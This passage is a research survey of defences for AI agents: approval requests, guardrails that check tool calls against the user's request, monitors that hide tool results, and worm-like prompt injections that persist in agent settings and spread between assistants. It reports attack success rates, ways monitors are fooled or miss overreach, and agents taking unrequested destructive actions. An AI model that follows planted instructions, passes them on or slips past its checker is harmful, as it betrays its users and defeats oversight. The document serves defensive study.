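People tire of an agent that asks permission for every command. According to figures from Anthropic that Kim's team cites, users approve about 93% of Claude Code's requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate. The high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, since most requests are probably legitimate. The decline in attention is more worrying, because a user who has approved fifty harmless requests may approve a malicious one without reading it.

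The usual reply is that people should approve only a few consequential actions. This requires some way of recognising them, and information-flow control provides one. In the Flowsh tests, each defence asked for approval whenever it could not guarantee that a call was safe:

| Defence | Requests per completed office task | Requests per completed command-line task |
|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 6.7 | 9.7 |
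| Standard sandbox | 5.7 | 10.0 |
| Labels on the agent's context only | 1.8 | 9.4 |
| Flowsh | 1.2 | 0.4 |

In 39 of 45 attack runs, Flowsh's first request was about the attack. With the lax sandbox, a person would have seen about four requests before stopping an attack.

The approver in these tests was a program that always made the right decision. Kim's team acknowledges that nobody has checked whether people decide better when they receive fewer requests with more information about each. It is reasonable to expect that they would, since the requests are rarer and can name the file or server at risk, but a deployer should test this on staff before relying on it.

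An approval request should describe an action in terms the employee can judge. Anyone who knows the contract can answer "Send text from the contract to this outside address?", but answering "Allow this command?" requires predicting what a program will do. Each approval should also cover exactly one action. Otherwise, an agent could obtain approval for a €200 hotel and use it for a different booking. APPA ties each approval to the precise call and lets the agent use it once. LeanGuard does the same, and on DTap its confirmations expired after ten minutes.

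## Checking each tool call against the user's request

A tool call can satisfy every permission, label and policy rule and still not be what the user wanted. If the travel agent is allowed to book any hotel under €200, a booking for the wrong week will pass these checks. To catch this mistake, a guardrail has to compare the proposed call with the request. Requests are in ordinary language, so these guardrails usually rely on a second language model, which also makes mistakes.

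Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case with no attacker, adapted from the company's incident log. A user told an agent to "cancel my job". Trying to help, the agent looked up the jobs on a shared cluster and tried to delete the one with the closest name, although it might have belonged to someone else.

### Three types of misaligned call

She and colleagues classify misaligned calls by what the agent got wrong, with payments as the example:

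- *Wrong tool.* The user asks the agent to request $30 from Daniel, and the agent calls the tool that sends Daniel money.
- *Unsupported parameter.* The agent chooses the right tool but enters $300 when the user said $30.
- *Unjustified interpretation.* The user tells the agent to "handle" a payment request, and the agent pays it without asking. The user might have wanted to decline it.

Whether a request is clear depends on its context as well as its wording. "Book my usual hotel" is clear if the employee has stayed at the same hotel on every visit, but unclear if they have stayed at three different ones.

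Each type of misaligned call breaks a formal condition. Let $q$ be the user's request, $D$ the documentation for the available tools, and $h$ the history of earlier calls and their results. The agent proposes a tool $t$ with a set of parameter values $a$. A subtask $s$, from the set $S$ of possible subtasks, is a piece of work small enough for one call. The choice of tool is justified if

$$\text{ToolProven}(t,q,D) \iff \exists\, d \in D,\ s \in S:\ \text{SpecifiedBy}(t,d) \wedge \text{ContributeTo}(s,q) \wedge \text{RelevantTo}(d,s)$$

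The documentation must describe the tool, and the tool must be relevant to a subtask that advances the user's request. Paying Daniel fails this test because it does not help collect money from him.

The parameters are justified if

$$\text{ParamProven}(a,d_t,s_t,q,h) \iff \text{CanAddress}(d_t,a,s_t) \wedge \forall (p,v)\in a\ \ \exists\, e\in E(q,h):\ \text{DerivedFrom}(p,v,e)$$

Here $d_t$ and $s_t$ are the documentation and subtask that justified the tool, and $E(q,h)$ is the set of facts in the request and the history. The call has to accomplish the subtask, and every value $v$ of a parameter $p$ must follow from some fact $e$. The value doesn't have to appear word for word, so if the user owes two months' rent at 850 dollars a month, a payment of 1,700 dollars is supported.

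The interpretation is justified if

$$\text{InterpProven}(t,a,q,D,h,s_t) \iff \neg\exists\,(t',a'):\ (t',a')\not\equiv(t,a) \wedge \text{Admissible}(t',a',q,D,h,s_t)$$

An action is admissible if its tool and parameters are both justified for the subtask. The agent should act without asking only if no different action would be equally justified. If the user says "handle it", paying and declining to pay are both admissible, so the agent should ask before doing either. This standard is strict because most requests leave something open. Whoever applies it has to decide which differences the user would care about.

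### How ProvenanceGuard checks a call

She and her colleagues built ProvenanceGuard, a guardrail that applies these conditions. Provenance is the record of where something came from. The guardrail runs three checks in order and blocks the call at the first failure. The harness can then ask the user to confirm or clarify.

1. **Tool.** ProvenanceGuard confirms that the tool exists and reads a label, supplied by the tool's developer, that states whether the tool changes the environment. Calls that only retrieve information go through without further checks. For the rest, a language model judges whether the tool suits the subtask in the agent's plan.
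2. **Parameters.** The model separates values that should come from the context, such as an email's recipient, from text that the agent is meant to compose, such as the body. It then looks for evidence for each value in the first group and exempts the composed text.
3. **Interpretation.** The model reads the context and looks for actions that it would justify. If it finds more than one, ProvenanceGuard blocks the call. The prompt doesn't reveal the agent's proposed action, because a model that knows the proposal might rationalise it or go looking for a conflicting alternative.

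ProvenanceGuard checks only calls that change the environment, which saves time and avoids interrupting harmless searches. The automatic reviewer in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, similarly examines only tool calls that need approval because of their labels or settings, and commands that request more access than the sandbox allows. Routine actions inside the sandbox proceed without review. In both designs, a tool wrongly labelled as harmless could skip the check. ProvenanceGuard's filter also lets through read-only calls that leak data in a web address.

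Exempting composed text also means that an email to the right person passes even if its body contains a wrong price or a confidential paragraph, so a different check has to cover the content.

The tool check is also weaker than the formal condition because it compares the tool with the agent's own plan and doesn't separately test whether the plan serves the user's request. If the agent's plan is to send Daniel money, the payment tool fits the plan and the call may pass. She and colleagues recognise this problem and considered having the guardrail write its own plan, but that would take longer, and the guardrail's plan could be wrong when the agent's was right.

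### Results without an attacker

The evaluation of ProvenanceGuard used 388 traces from the WorkBench benchmark, each a record of GPT-4's calls to simulated tools and their results. Of these, 62 counted as misaligned because the agent had changed something in a way that departed from the expected actions. In the other 326, the agent completed at least part of the task correctly.

The second set came from Agent-SafetyBench and consisted mostly of requests with missing information. GPT-5 produced the traces, and two of the researchers labelled them by hand. The resulting set had 148 misaligned traces and 34 aligned ones.

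Eleven models took turns as the checker, and each judged every trace five times. The researchers compared ProvenanceGuard with two simpler guardrails. One gave the model the definitions of the three types and asked for a verdict. The other asked it to look for evidence as well, but in a single prompt. The table gives averages over the 11 models:

| Measure | Simple judge | Single evidence prompt | ProvenanceGuard |
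|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned traces missed, Agent-SafetyBench | 44.3% | 14.7% | 2.1% |
| Misaligned traces missed, WorkBench | 32.4% | 20.9% | 18.7% |
| Aligned traces interrupted, Agent-SafetyBench | 10.9% | 12.0% | 14.5% |
| Successful traces interrupted, WorkBench | 31.2% | 36.8% | 13.0% |

Most of the improvement in detection comes from asking for evidence, even in a single prompt. On WorkBench, splitting the work into stages reduced misses only slightly but cut interruptions by almost two thirds compared with the single evidence prompt. Part of that reduction may come from the filter, since a guardrail that ignores searches has fewer chances to interrupt. The study didn't measure the filter's effect separately.

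ProvenanceGuard did best on unclear requests. With it, all 11 models missed fewer than 5% of the misaligned traces on Agent-SafetyBench, including small models that missed more than half when used as simple judges. The choice of model mattered much more on WorkBench, which has a broader mix of mistakes. Gemini 3 Flash missed 0.3% there, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite missed 51.0%.

Two strong models missed more on WorkBench with ProvenanceGuard than as simple judges. GPT-5's miss rate rose from 2.3% to 7.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 13.1% to 19.5%. But both models also interrupted fewer successful traces. The share fell from 45.2% to 13.2% for GPT-5 and from 40% to about 5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A company that can tolerate frequent interruptions might prefer the simple judge with these models.

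With only 34 aligned traces, the 14.5% interruption rate corresponds to about five interrupted traces, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 30%. The statistical tests found no significant increase over the simple judge, but they could easily have missed one.

Neither benchmark recorded the agent's plans, so GPT-5 reconstructed them. Its input included each tool call, so it may have written plans that made wrong calls look sensible. The guardrail could perform better or worse with real plans.

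The traces were also fixed, so the study doesn't measure whether an agent finished more tasks correctly after an interruption. The tests involved no attacker, and the researchers deliberately left out prompt injection, so their error rates don't apply to an agent that is following planted instructions.

The additional checks cost little. ProvenanceGuard cost an average of $0.011 per trace across four commercial models, compared with $0.003 for the simple judge. It took 2.9 seconds with a fast commercial model and 7.5 seconds with a small model on the researchers' own hardware.

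### How many tasks it would interrupt

In the WorkBench sample, 16% of the traces were misaligned. A well-built agent in everyday use might have a much lower rate. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 tasks are misaligned and that the WorkBench error rates apply. ProvenanceGuard would catch about 81 of the 100 and miss 19. It would also interrupt 13.0% of the other 9,900 tasks, or about 1,287. The same calculation for the alternatives gives:

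| Guardrail | Misaligned tasks caught | Misaligned tasks missed | Other tasks interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple judge, average | 68 | 32 | 3,089 |
| Single evidence prompt, average | 79 | 21 | 3,643 |
| ProvenanceGuard, average | 81 | 19 | 1,287 |
| ProvenanceGuard with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80 | 20 | about 480 |
| ProvenanceGuard with Gemini 3 Flash | nearly 100 | fewer than 1 | about 1,700 |

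On average, then, ProvenanceGuard interrupts about 16 other tasks for each misaligned one it catches, and the simple judge about 45.

Some of these interruptions may be warranted, because WorkBench also counts lucky guesses as successes. For example, if an employee asks an agent to move "the meeting with Sam" to Friday and the calendar has two meetings with Sam, a guardrail would be right to stop the agent and ask which one, even if the agent had picked the expected meeting.

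She and her colleagues didn't measure how many of the interruptions were of this kind, but the hand-labelled traces suggest that many were not. Two people had judged those 34 traces to be aligned, with unclear requests in mind, and ProvenanceGuard still interrupted 14.5% of them.

The total also depends on the kind of work. The WorkBench sample included only tasks involving tools that can change something, so an agent that mostly answers questions would trigger the guardrail much less often. A deployer could reduce the total further by running the interpretation check only on calls that are hard to undo, but this would let through more small mistakes.

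### Checking for attacks and skipped steps

Other researchers have tested guardrails while an agent is working, which also shows how the agent responds to a failed check. Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, trained a checking model called TS-Guard to recognise harmful calls and calls caused by an attack. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, trained a smaller model for much the same purpose and compared it with TS-Guard. Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian Agent Bench*, built a benchmark, GuardianAgentBench, and three guardrails aimed mainly at ordinary mistakes. The systems differ in what they check and in what they tell the agent:

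| System | What it checks | What the agent receives after a failed check |
|---|---|---|
| ProvenanceGuard | Evidence for the tool, the parameters and the interpretation | A block, with the option of asking the user |
| TS-Guard | Whether the request is harmful, whether an attack prompted the call, and how safe the call is | The full analysis and a chance to revise the call |
| StepGuard | Whether the call is safe, and the type of risk | Whatever the deployer decides |
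| GuardianAgentBench's guardrails | Invalid parameters, skipped steps, and redundant or irrelevant calls | A list of problems and up to two retries, then a block and an alert to a person |

**ToolSafe.** The researchers compared feedback with LlamaFirewall, an existing framework that ends the task when it detects an attack. They ran both on AgentDojo, with TS-Guard as the checker and GPT-4o as the agent:

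| Set-up | Attack success rate | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No guardrail | 56.2% | 26.9% |
| TS-Guard, ending the task | 1.0% | 20.8% |
| TS-Guard, with feedback | 1.2% | 42.8% |

Both set-ups stopped nearly all the attacks, but the agent completed twice as many tasks when it received feedback as when the task was ended. The version that ended the task also had a separate filter on its input, which may explain some of the difference. A second agent, built on Qwen2.5-14B, showed almost no improvement in task success, which stayed at about 43%. Attacks had succeeded against it only 17.6% of the time, so there were fewer hijacked tasks for the feedback to correct.

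TS-Guard's feedback worked better when it included an explanation. On Agent Security Bench, another collection of attacks, planted instructions succeeded against the Qwen agent 86.5% of the time without a guardrail, 26.0% when TS-Guard returned only a safety rating, and 7.0% when it also explained its reasoning. Adding the explanation also raised success on user tasks from 52.5% to 58.1%. However, feedback gives the agent more to read. On AgentDojo, it increased the length of the context by 36% for GPT-4o and 89% for Qwen.

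**StepGuard.** Zheng and colleagues set out to correct a bias in existing checkers, many of which block too much or too little. Their training data included pairs of traces that were identical up to a risky step, where one took a safe action and the other an unsafe one, so the model couldn't succeed just by noticing a powerful tool or an attack in the context. During training, they also gave more weight to whichever class, safe or unsafe, the model was judging less accurately.

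They tested the result with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the agent, on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a newer benchmark of the same kind. They also used AgentHarm, in which the malicious requests come from the user:

| Measure | No guardrail | TS-Guard | StepGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, attack success rate | 25.1% | 6.2% | 1.2% |
| AgentDojo, ordinary tasks completed | 89.7% | 92.8% | 90.7% |
| AgentDyn, attack success rate | 21.2% | 13.8% | 9.3% |
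| AgentDyn, ordinary tasks completed | 73.3% | 70.0% | 66.7% |
| AgentHarm, score on malicious tasks | 22.8 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| AgentHarm, ordinary tasks completed | 70.9% | 58.4% | 52.8% |

StepGuard is the better choice on AgentDojo if stopping attacks matters most, and it barely reduces the useful work the agent completes there. On AgentHarm, however, the agent completed about a quarter fewer ordinary tasks with StepGuard than without a guardrail.

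The extra weight during training mostly reduced over-blocking. Compared with standard training, it raised task success on AgentDojo from 85.3% to 90.7%, while the attack success rate rose from 0.9% to 1.2%. StepGuard is fast enough for routine use, at 0.6 seconds per call, or about 7% of the time an AgentDojo task takes.

Zheng's team generated the training data with a language model, so they also tested StepGuard on 100 human-checked traces from an NVIDIA dataset. It correctly identified 88% of the unsafe traces and 76% of the safe ones. False alarms on about a quarter of safe traces would be a heavy burden, but half of the safe traces in this test contained an attack that the agent had resisted, which makes them harder to judge than everyday work.

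**GuardianAgentBench** contains 580 scenarios covering work such as email, calendars and customer service. The tools behave normally in 398 of them and return errors, incomplete data, excessive data, several possible matches or planted instructions in the other 182. Claude Opus 4.5, running in the LlamaIndex framework, failed 151 scenarios without guardrails. With guardrails, it succeeded in 30 of those 151 (19.9%) and failed only 2 of the 429 it had passed without them (0.5%).

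That 0.5% isn't comparable with ProvenanceGuard's 13.0%, because Naik and colleagues counted only tasks that went from success to failure, while She and colleagues counted every interruption. The 0.5% therefore leaves out cases where an agent receives a mistaken correction, retries and still finishes the job. The results also combine normal and altered scenarios, so they don't show how well the guardrails stop planted instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the scenarios, ran the guardrails and judged the outcomes, which may have favoured corrections that match its own preferences, although its judgments agreed with people's in 56 of 60 sampled cases.

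The benchmark's most useful finding for a deployer is how often agents fail by skipping steps. The main error was leaving out a required call in almost half of Claude Opus 4.5's failures and 57% of GPT-5.2 Pro's. An agent might, for example, create a calendar event without first checking for conflicts. ProvenanceGuard would probably allow this, because the call to create the event uses the right tool and has well-supported parameters. To catch such errors, a guardrail has to check whether the required earlier calls were made.

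Safety guidance in the system prompt raised Claude Opus 4.5's score by 0.4 points and slightly lowered GPT-5.2 Pro's. The guardrails did better than the guidance for all six models tested, with gains of 2.8 to 7.7 points.

### When the checker reads the same text as the agent

Yang and colleagues object that a model guarding an agent shares the agent's basic weakness. The guard model has to process the same tainted context, so a planted instruction that deceives the agent may deceive the guard model too.

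This could happen even if ProvenanceGuard's checker works correctly, because its parameter condition accepts any fact in the history as evidence, whatever its source. If a fraudulent invoice in the history contains an account number, a payment to that account meets the condition because the number can be traced to the invoice. The taint labels used in information-flow control could help by letting only trusted content justify a payee, but She and colleagues didn't test such a rule.

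Tainted text can also make a checker flag safe calls. Mou and colleagues had several models judge 1,220 recorded calls from AgentDojo, of which 352 were unsafe. GPT-4o caught all the unsafe calls, but its overall accuracy was 55.7%, so it also flagged about 62% of the safe ones. They found that many models flagged calls just because an injection was present, even when the agent had ignored it. TS-Guard, which was trained on such cases, flagged about 7% of the safe calls and missed 10.5% of the unsafe ones, so this training helps considerably.

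The results for TS-Guard and StepGuard partly answer the objection, because both read the tainted history and still prevented most attacks. But the attacks in those benchmarks targeted the agent, and an attacker who knows about the checker could write text to target both. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test attackers who adapt.

Yang and colleagues propose an isolated supervisor model that examines each call, its parameters and the origin of the prompt behind it, backed by limits outside any model. This isolation separates the supervisor's work from the agent's, but it doesn't by itself prevent an attacker's text from reaching the supervisor.

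A checker that never receives the tool results would address the objection more directly. Anthropic built one for Claude Code's auto mode, in which a model approves most actions instead of the user. The checker receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes tool results because planted instructions arrive in them. It also removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the checker to make a bad decision.

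The checker often doesn't need the missing text. If text on a web page leads the agent to send stored passwords to an outside address, the checker can detect, without reading the page, that the user never asked for this. An attacker's words can still reach the checker if the agent copies them into the call.

Each action goes first to a fast filter that answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking. If the filter objects, the same model reconsiders the action with step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic measured both versions:

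| Test set | Error | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls by employees' agents | Harmless calls blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that exceeded the user's request | Dangerous actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Dangerous actions allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% is about nine actions from a small sample. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent overwrites the shared history. This is the unjustified interpretation that She and colleagues describe, and hiding the tool results does not help prevent it.

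With a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 200 calls would have a 55% chance of at least one false alarm if errors were independent. Anthropic therefore returns the reason for each block to the agent and tells it to find a safer way and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the harness stops the agent and escalates to the user.

Hiding tool results deprives the checker of the evidence ProvenanceGuard relies on. If an agent tries to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the checker can't tell whether the agent got it from a query result or made it up. Some legitimate actions also follow instructions in a tool's result. *RAISED* (2026) gives the example of a service that asks for a code sent to the user's inbox. An agent that ignored every such instruction would fail the task, and a checker that can't see the instruction has less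 reason to approve the next step.

More context doesn't always improve a checker. When Anthropic gave its checker the agent's messages and the tool results, the checker became worse at catching actions that exceeded the request. When it saw only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

The harness can restore some of the missing information from trusted sources. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the checker more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the improved checker caught about half of those the earlier version had missed and missed about 2% of those the earlier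 version had caught. Over all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. In a separate study, the checker blocked 89% of dangerous commands, while paid testers shown the same commands refused 13.6%.

In another test, which Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 72 prompt-injection scenarios, each run ten times, succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But the same models resisted nearly all the attacks without auto mode, with an average success rate of 0.09%, so the result is limited evidence for the checker.

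The result for GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex is more informative. Attacks succeeded 19.0% of the time with full access and 5.8% of the time with Auto-review. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes Auto-review as a separate agent that approves or denies actions crossing the sandbox's boundary. Full access also removes the sandbox, so the reviewer may account for only part of the difference.

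A fixed rule avoids the problem because text can't override it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) analyses a monitor that withdraws tools from an agent as soon as the agent reads untrusted content. If each injection consists of a single call, permanently withdrawing every tool an injection could use is provably secure under the paper's definition, whichever model the agent runs on. But once the agent has read any untrusted content, it can no longer do legitimate work that needs those tools.

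For tasks where that loss is unacceptable, a deployer could run two model-based checks on each call and let it proceed only if both approved. One would receive only the request and the call, to resist planted instructions, and the other would receive the full history, to trace the parameters. An attacker who deceived the second check would still have to deceive the first, but the two together would block more legitimate calls than either alone. Neither Anthropic nor She and colleagues tested the combination.

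## Stopping planted instructions from spreading between agents

A guardrail that checks one agent's tool calls can miss harm that builds up across several agents. Suppose the travel agent reads a hotel's web page that contains a planted instruction and saves the instruction in its notes. A week later, it copies the instruction from its notes into a trip summary. The expenses agent reads the summary and saves the instruction too. Reading pages, taking notes and writing summaries are part of these agents' jobs, so no single step looks wrong.

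Planted instructions spread between agents in a three-stage cycle. An agent stores untrusted text, reads it again later, and passes it on through an ordinary action. An agent is infected once it has stored the text and will act on it. A defence has to block at least one stage to keep an infected agent from infecting others.

### Evidence that instructions can spread

The first demonstration was Morris II (2024), which targeted email assistants. Its creators tested it in a closed system with 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. In one configuration, about one in five messages the assistants wrote compromised a new assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the test showed such an attack was feasible but was not an outbreak on public email systems.

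*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) tested newer models in a setting that gave the attacker less to work with. Each simulated person had an assistant with its own private memory, running in the OpenClaw harness. The assistants could not message one another, so an instruction could spread only through documents that their users shared for ordinary reasons. The researchers planted an instruction in one document and ran 36 simulated workplaces and households, with 3 to 12 people in each, twice per model:

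| Model | Assistants that kept the attacker's goal | Assistants that could also pass it on | Runs with a chain of at least four infected assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 32% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 37% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 73% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 71% | 76% |

The attack cost more to develop against stronger models. The researchers needed 4,002 trial jobs to find an attack that spread among GPT-5.6 Luna assistants, and they stopped testing Grok 4.6 after 571 because of the cost. They warn that this doesn't show that Grok is immune, since GPT-5.6 Luna had looked similarly resistant at that point in the search.

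However, more capable models aren't always more resistant. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, passed self-spreading ideas along chains of agents that met in pairs and lost their conversation history between meetings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread the ideas even when the researchers put them in its own standing instructions. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model.

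There is little sign so far of planted instructions spreading between agents in public. Papadopoulos and colleagues searched posts up to mid-March 2026 on Moltbook, a social network for agents, and found about 2,000 that seemed to be attempts to start such spread. In nearly every cluster of these posts, a few accounts had written most of them, and the copies stopped soon after those accounts did. According to *Share-Borne AI Virus*, OpenAI reported in September 2026 that self-copying injections had emerged while it was training its models against attacks. OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tool calls.

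### Written precautions

The easiest defence to add is a warning in the agent's standing instructions. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested three levels of warning against a self-spreading attack on OpenClaw. The attack was designed to make an agent write planted text into its own settings, act on the text the next time it started, and pass it on to other agents. An attempt counted as successful only if the agent did all three.

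Without added defences, the attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials across five models. Success rates ranged from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. The defence tests used four of these models, on which the attack succeeded in 65% of trials without defences.

The researchers took the precautions from advice that OpenClaw users had published. The first level asks for general caution, such as checking with the user before acting outside the system. The second adds that the agent must treat web pages, emails and other people's messages as data and not as instructions. The third also forbids the agent to change its own settings because such content asks it to. The table gives attack success rates by the route the planted text took:

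| Route | No precautions | General caution | Content treated as data | Settings protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 54% | 45% | 45% | 25% |
| Skill | 81% | 65% | 75% | 50% |
| Direct message | 59% | 55% | 40% | 35% |
| All routes | 65% | 55% | 53% | 37% |

With 180 trials at each level, the difference between 55% and 53% could easily be chance. The third level clearly helped, but the attack still worked more than a third of the time. In most of these failures, the model found the precaution and the planted text in the same trusted file and gave them equal authority. Skills remained the most dangerous route because their text arrives through installation, and the precautions did little to make the agent distrust installed text. A deployer therefore has to vet skills separately.

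Papadopoulos and colleagues had much better results with a short paragraph warning agents that some ideas are built to spread themselves, and that a request to do something and also pass it on is a sign of one. This warning stopped the spread almost completely in their chains of agents. They then spent 15 rounds adapting their attacks on Claude Haiku 4.5 to get around the warning. Most of the more than 150 new versions infected no agents, and none spread past the first agent it infected.

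The two results may differ because the warnings address different things. AgentWorm's precautions concern where text comes from and what it may change, while the warning in *Mind Viruses* describes an explicit instruction to spread, which every successful attack in that study needed. The studies also used different models, and the attacks in *Mind Viruses* had to persuade agents in conversation, whereas AgentWorm could also use skills. Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that a more sophisticated attack might get past their warning.

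The warning takes almost no effort to add, so a deployer might as well use it, but neither study gives a good reason to rely on wording alone. A deployer should also check that agents still pass on legitimate notices. A notice like "Update your calendar and tell your team" combines an action with a request to pass it on, which is the combination agents are told to refuse.

### Why zero successful attacks can mislead

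Controls outside the model don't depend on its judgment. OpenClaw can limit shell commands to a short list, or disable the shell entirely. It can also run the agent's tools in a sandbox, here a temporary container whose file changes disappear when the session ends. Zhang and colleagues tested both kinds of control with the same four models:

| Stage of the attack | No added control | Command restrictions | Sandbox |
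|---|---|---|---|
| Agent stores the planted text in its settings | 79% | 75% | 0% |
| Attacker's action runs after a restart | 71% | 0% | 0% |
| Agent passes the text on | 76% | 70% | 0% |
| All three | 65% | 0% | 0% |

Command restrictions reduced the attack success rate to zero but barely affected the spread. Success required all three stages, so blocking one was enough. The restrictions applied to the shell, while the agent edited its settings with a file tool and contacted other agents with a messaging tool.

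Zhang and colleagues call the resulting agents "asymptomatic carriers". Their operators would see no harmful commands while the planted text kept spreading. The text could cause harm as soon as it reached an agent without the restrictions, or if an operator relaxed them. Waiting wouldn't help either, because in 90 separate runs, no agent removed the text from its settings during five restarts after infection.

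The sandbox worked because it kept the changes from reaching the agent's real settings. This protection comes from the sandbox's design, so it should hold for any model, provided the attacker can't escape the sandbox.

The zero for passing the text on doesn't rule out an agent reading and relaying planted text within a single session, because the researchers measured it by giving the agent a harmless prompt in a new conversation. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, found that such relaying can happen. When they disabled file writing in one agent framework, the planted text no longer persisted but could still spread, while disabling only messaging stopped the spread but let the text persist. Preventing both persistence and spread required disabling file writing and messaging together, and an agent without either can't do much work.

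A sandbox that discards every change also discards notes the agent is supposed to keep. The AgentWorm trials measured only attacks, so they don't show how much useful work would be lost. In the Flowsh tests, Kim's team found that an agent that couldn't save files was nearly useless for programming.

Making only the settings read-only would restrict the agents less. In the chains that Papadopoulos and colleagues built, each agent could edit one file that the harness loaded into its standing instructions at every start. Agents that stored the planted text in this file infected the next agent 55% of the time. Agents that stored it elsewhere did so 17% of the time, mostly because they never mentioned it again. The agents chose where to store the text, so some of the gap may exist because those that stored it elsewhere were already more reluctant to spread it. Still, the gap suggests that protecting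 this file would prevent much of the spread, but not all of it.

### How many operators use the sandbox

On 27 April 2026, Zhang and colleagues collected every OpenClaw configuration file they could find through the public index of GitHub, a code-hosting site. They found 104 files and had 82 left after removing duplicates and files they couldn't parse.

None of the 82 configurations enabled the sandbox, and only 3 restricted commands, but 51 (62%) controlled who could connect to the agent. Among the 36 that were backups of configurations people had run, 29 had this access control and none had the sandbox or command restrictions. These operators had evidently thought about security, but access control doesn't protect against instructions planted in text the agent reads for a legitimate user.

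The sample is small and far from random. OpenClaw had more than 40,000 active instances at the time, and people who publish their configuration may be less careful than companies that keep it private. Of the original 104 files, 49 were templates and only 14 came from active deployments. An operator could also run the whole agent inside a container, which this file would not show. The survey is therefore good evidence that public examples lacked the sandbox in April, but it can't establish what share of all deployments lacked it.

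Public examples matter because people copy them. The researchers also scanned 393 community templates for an agent's personality and found that 55% had no security instructions. Fewer than five of the templates protected the agent's settings from requests by others.

Zhang and colleagues argue that OpenClaw should ship with the sandbox on, so that operators have to turn it off deliberately. This would protect the many people who never change a default. But people also turn off protections that get in their way. One operator reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day on command approvals before downgrading to avoid them. Operators are more likely to leave the sandbox on if it lets agents keep legitimate memories, which requires a way to decide which memories are safe.

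OpenClaw's defaults were still permissive several months later. *Share-Borne AI Virus*, from September, notes that the harness stored memories without screening them and let agents contact any public website.

### How much cleaning up would help

An operator might prefer to find infected agents and reset them. To estimate how well this would work, Zhang and colleagues used a standard epidemic model in which each agent is either susceptible or infected, and a cleaned agent can catch the infection again. The model has four inputs:

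- $N$ is the number of agents, which they set to 40,000.
- $k$ is the number of other agents that each agent contacts in one cycle of interaction.
- $s$ is the attack success rate, used as the chance that a contact with an infected agent infects a susceptible one.
- $\gamma$ is the share of infected agents that operators clean in each cycle.

At the start, when nearly everyone is susceptible, one infected agent infects $ks$ others in a cycle, so one infection becomes $1+ks$. Cleaning leaves a share $1-\gamma$ of infections in place. The researchers converted both into continuous rates:

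$$\beta_c=\ln(1+ks), \qquad \gamma_c=-\ln(1-\gamma)$$

Here $\beta_c$ is the rate of infection and $\gamma_c$ the rate of cleaning. If $I$ is the number of infected agents at time $t$, it changes as

$$\frac{dI}{dt}=\beta_c I\left(1-\frac{I}{N}\right)-\gamma_c I$$

The first term shrinks as fewer susceptible agents remain. The number of infected agents settles at the level $I^*$ where new infections and cleaning balance:

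$$I^*=N\left(1-\frac{\gamma_c}{\beta_c}\right)$$

If cleaning is at least as fast as infection, $I^*$ is zero and the outbreak dies out.

In the published case, each agent has five contacts per cycle and 63% of attacks succeed, so $ks$ is 3.15 and $\beta_c$ is $\ln 4.15$, or about 1.42. If operators clean 5% of infected agents per cycle, $\gamma_c$ is about 0.051 and 96% of agents stay infected. If they clean half, $\gamma_c$ is about 0.69 and 51% stay infected.

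Fewer contacts make a large difference, but only when cleaning is fast. The same formula gives:

| Contacts per cycle | Infected when operators clean 5% per cycle | Infected when operators clean 50% per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96% | 51% |
| 2 | 94% | 15% |
| 1 | 90% | 0% |

By the same formula, an outbreak dies out if $ks$ is no greater than $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. With five contacts, the attack success rate must be at most 20% if operators clean half of the infected agents each cycle, and at most about 1% if they clean 5%. Even with the strictest written precautions, the success rate is 37%, which is too high in either case.

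These figures are a projection, and nobody has observed an outbreak of this kind. The model assumes that any agent is equally likely to contact any other. Real agents mostly interact with the same few others, which may already be infected or may never be exposed. Zhang and colleagues also expect real outbreaks to be slower than their tests suggest, because busy channels dilute the planted text and people may notice odd requests.

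The simulations in *Share-Borne AI Virus* give an idea of how much mixing between assistants matters. In the three largest settings, with 30 assistants each, infections rose at a roughly steady rate of about one every two time steps. More than half of infected assistants infected nobody, while the fifth that infected the most others caused 69% of the spread. Without any cleaning of infected assistants, the attack still reached 60% to 80% of assistants using GPT-5.6 Luna and at least 90% of those using GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

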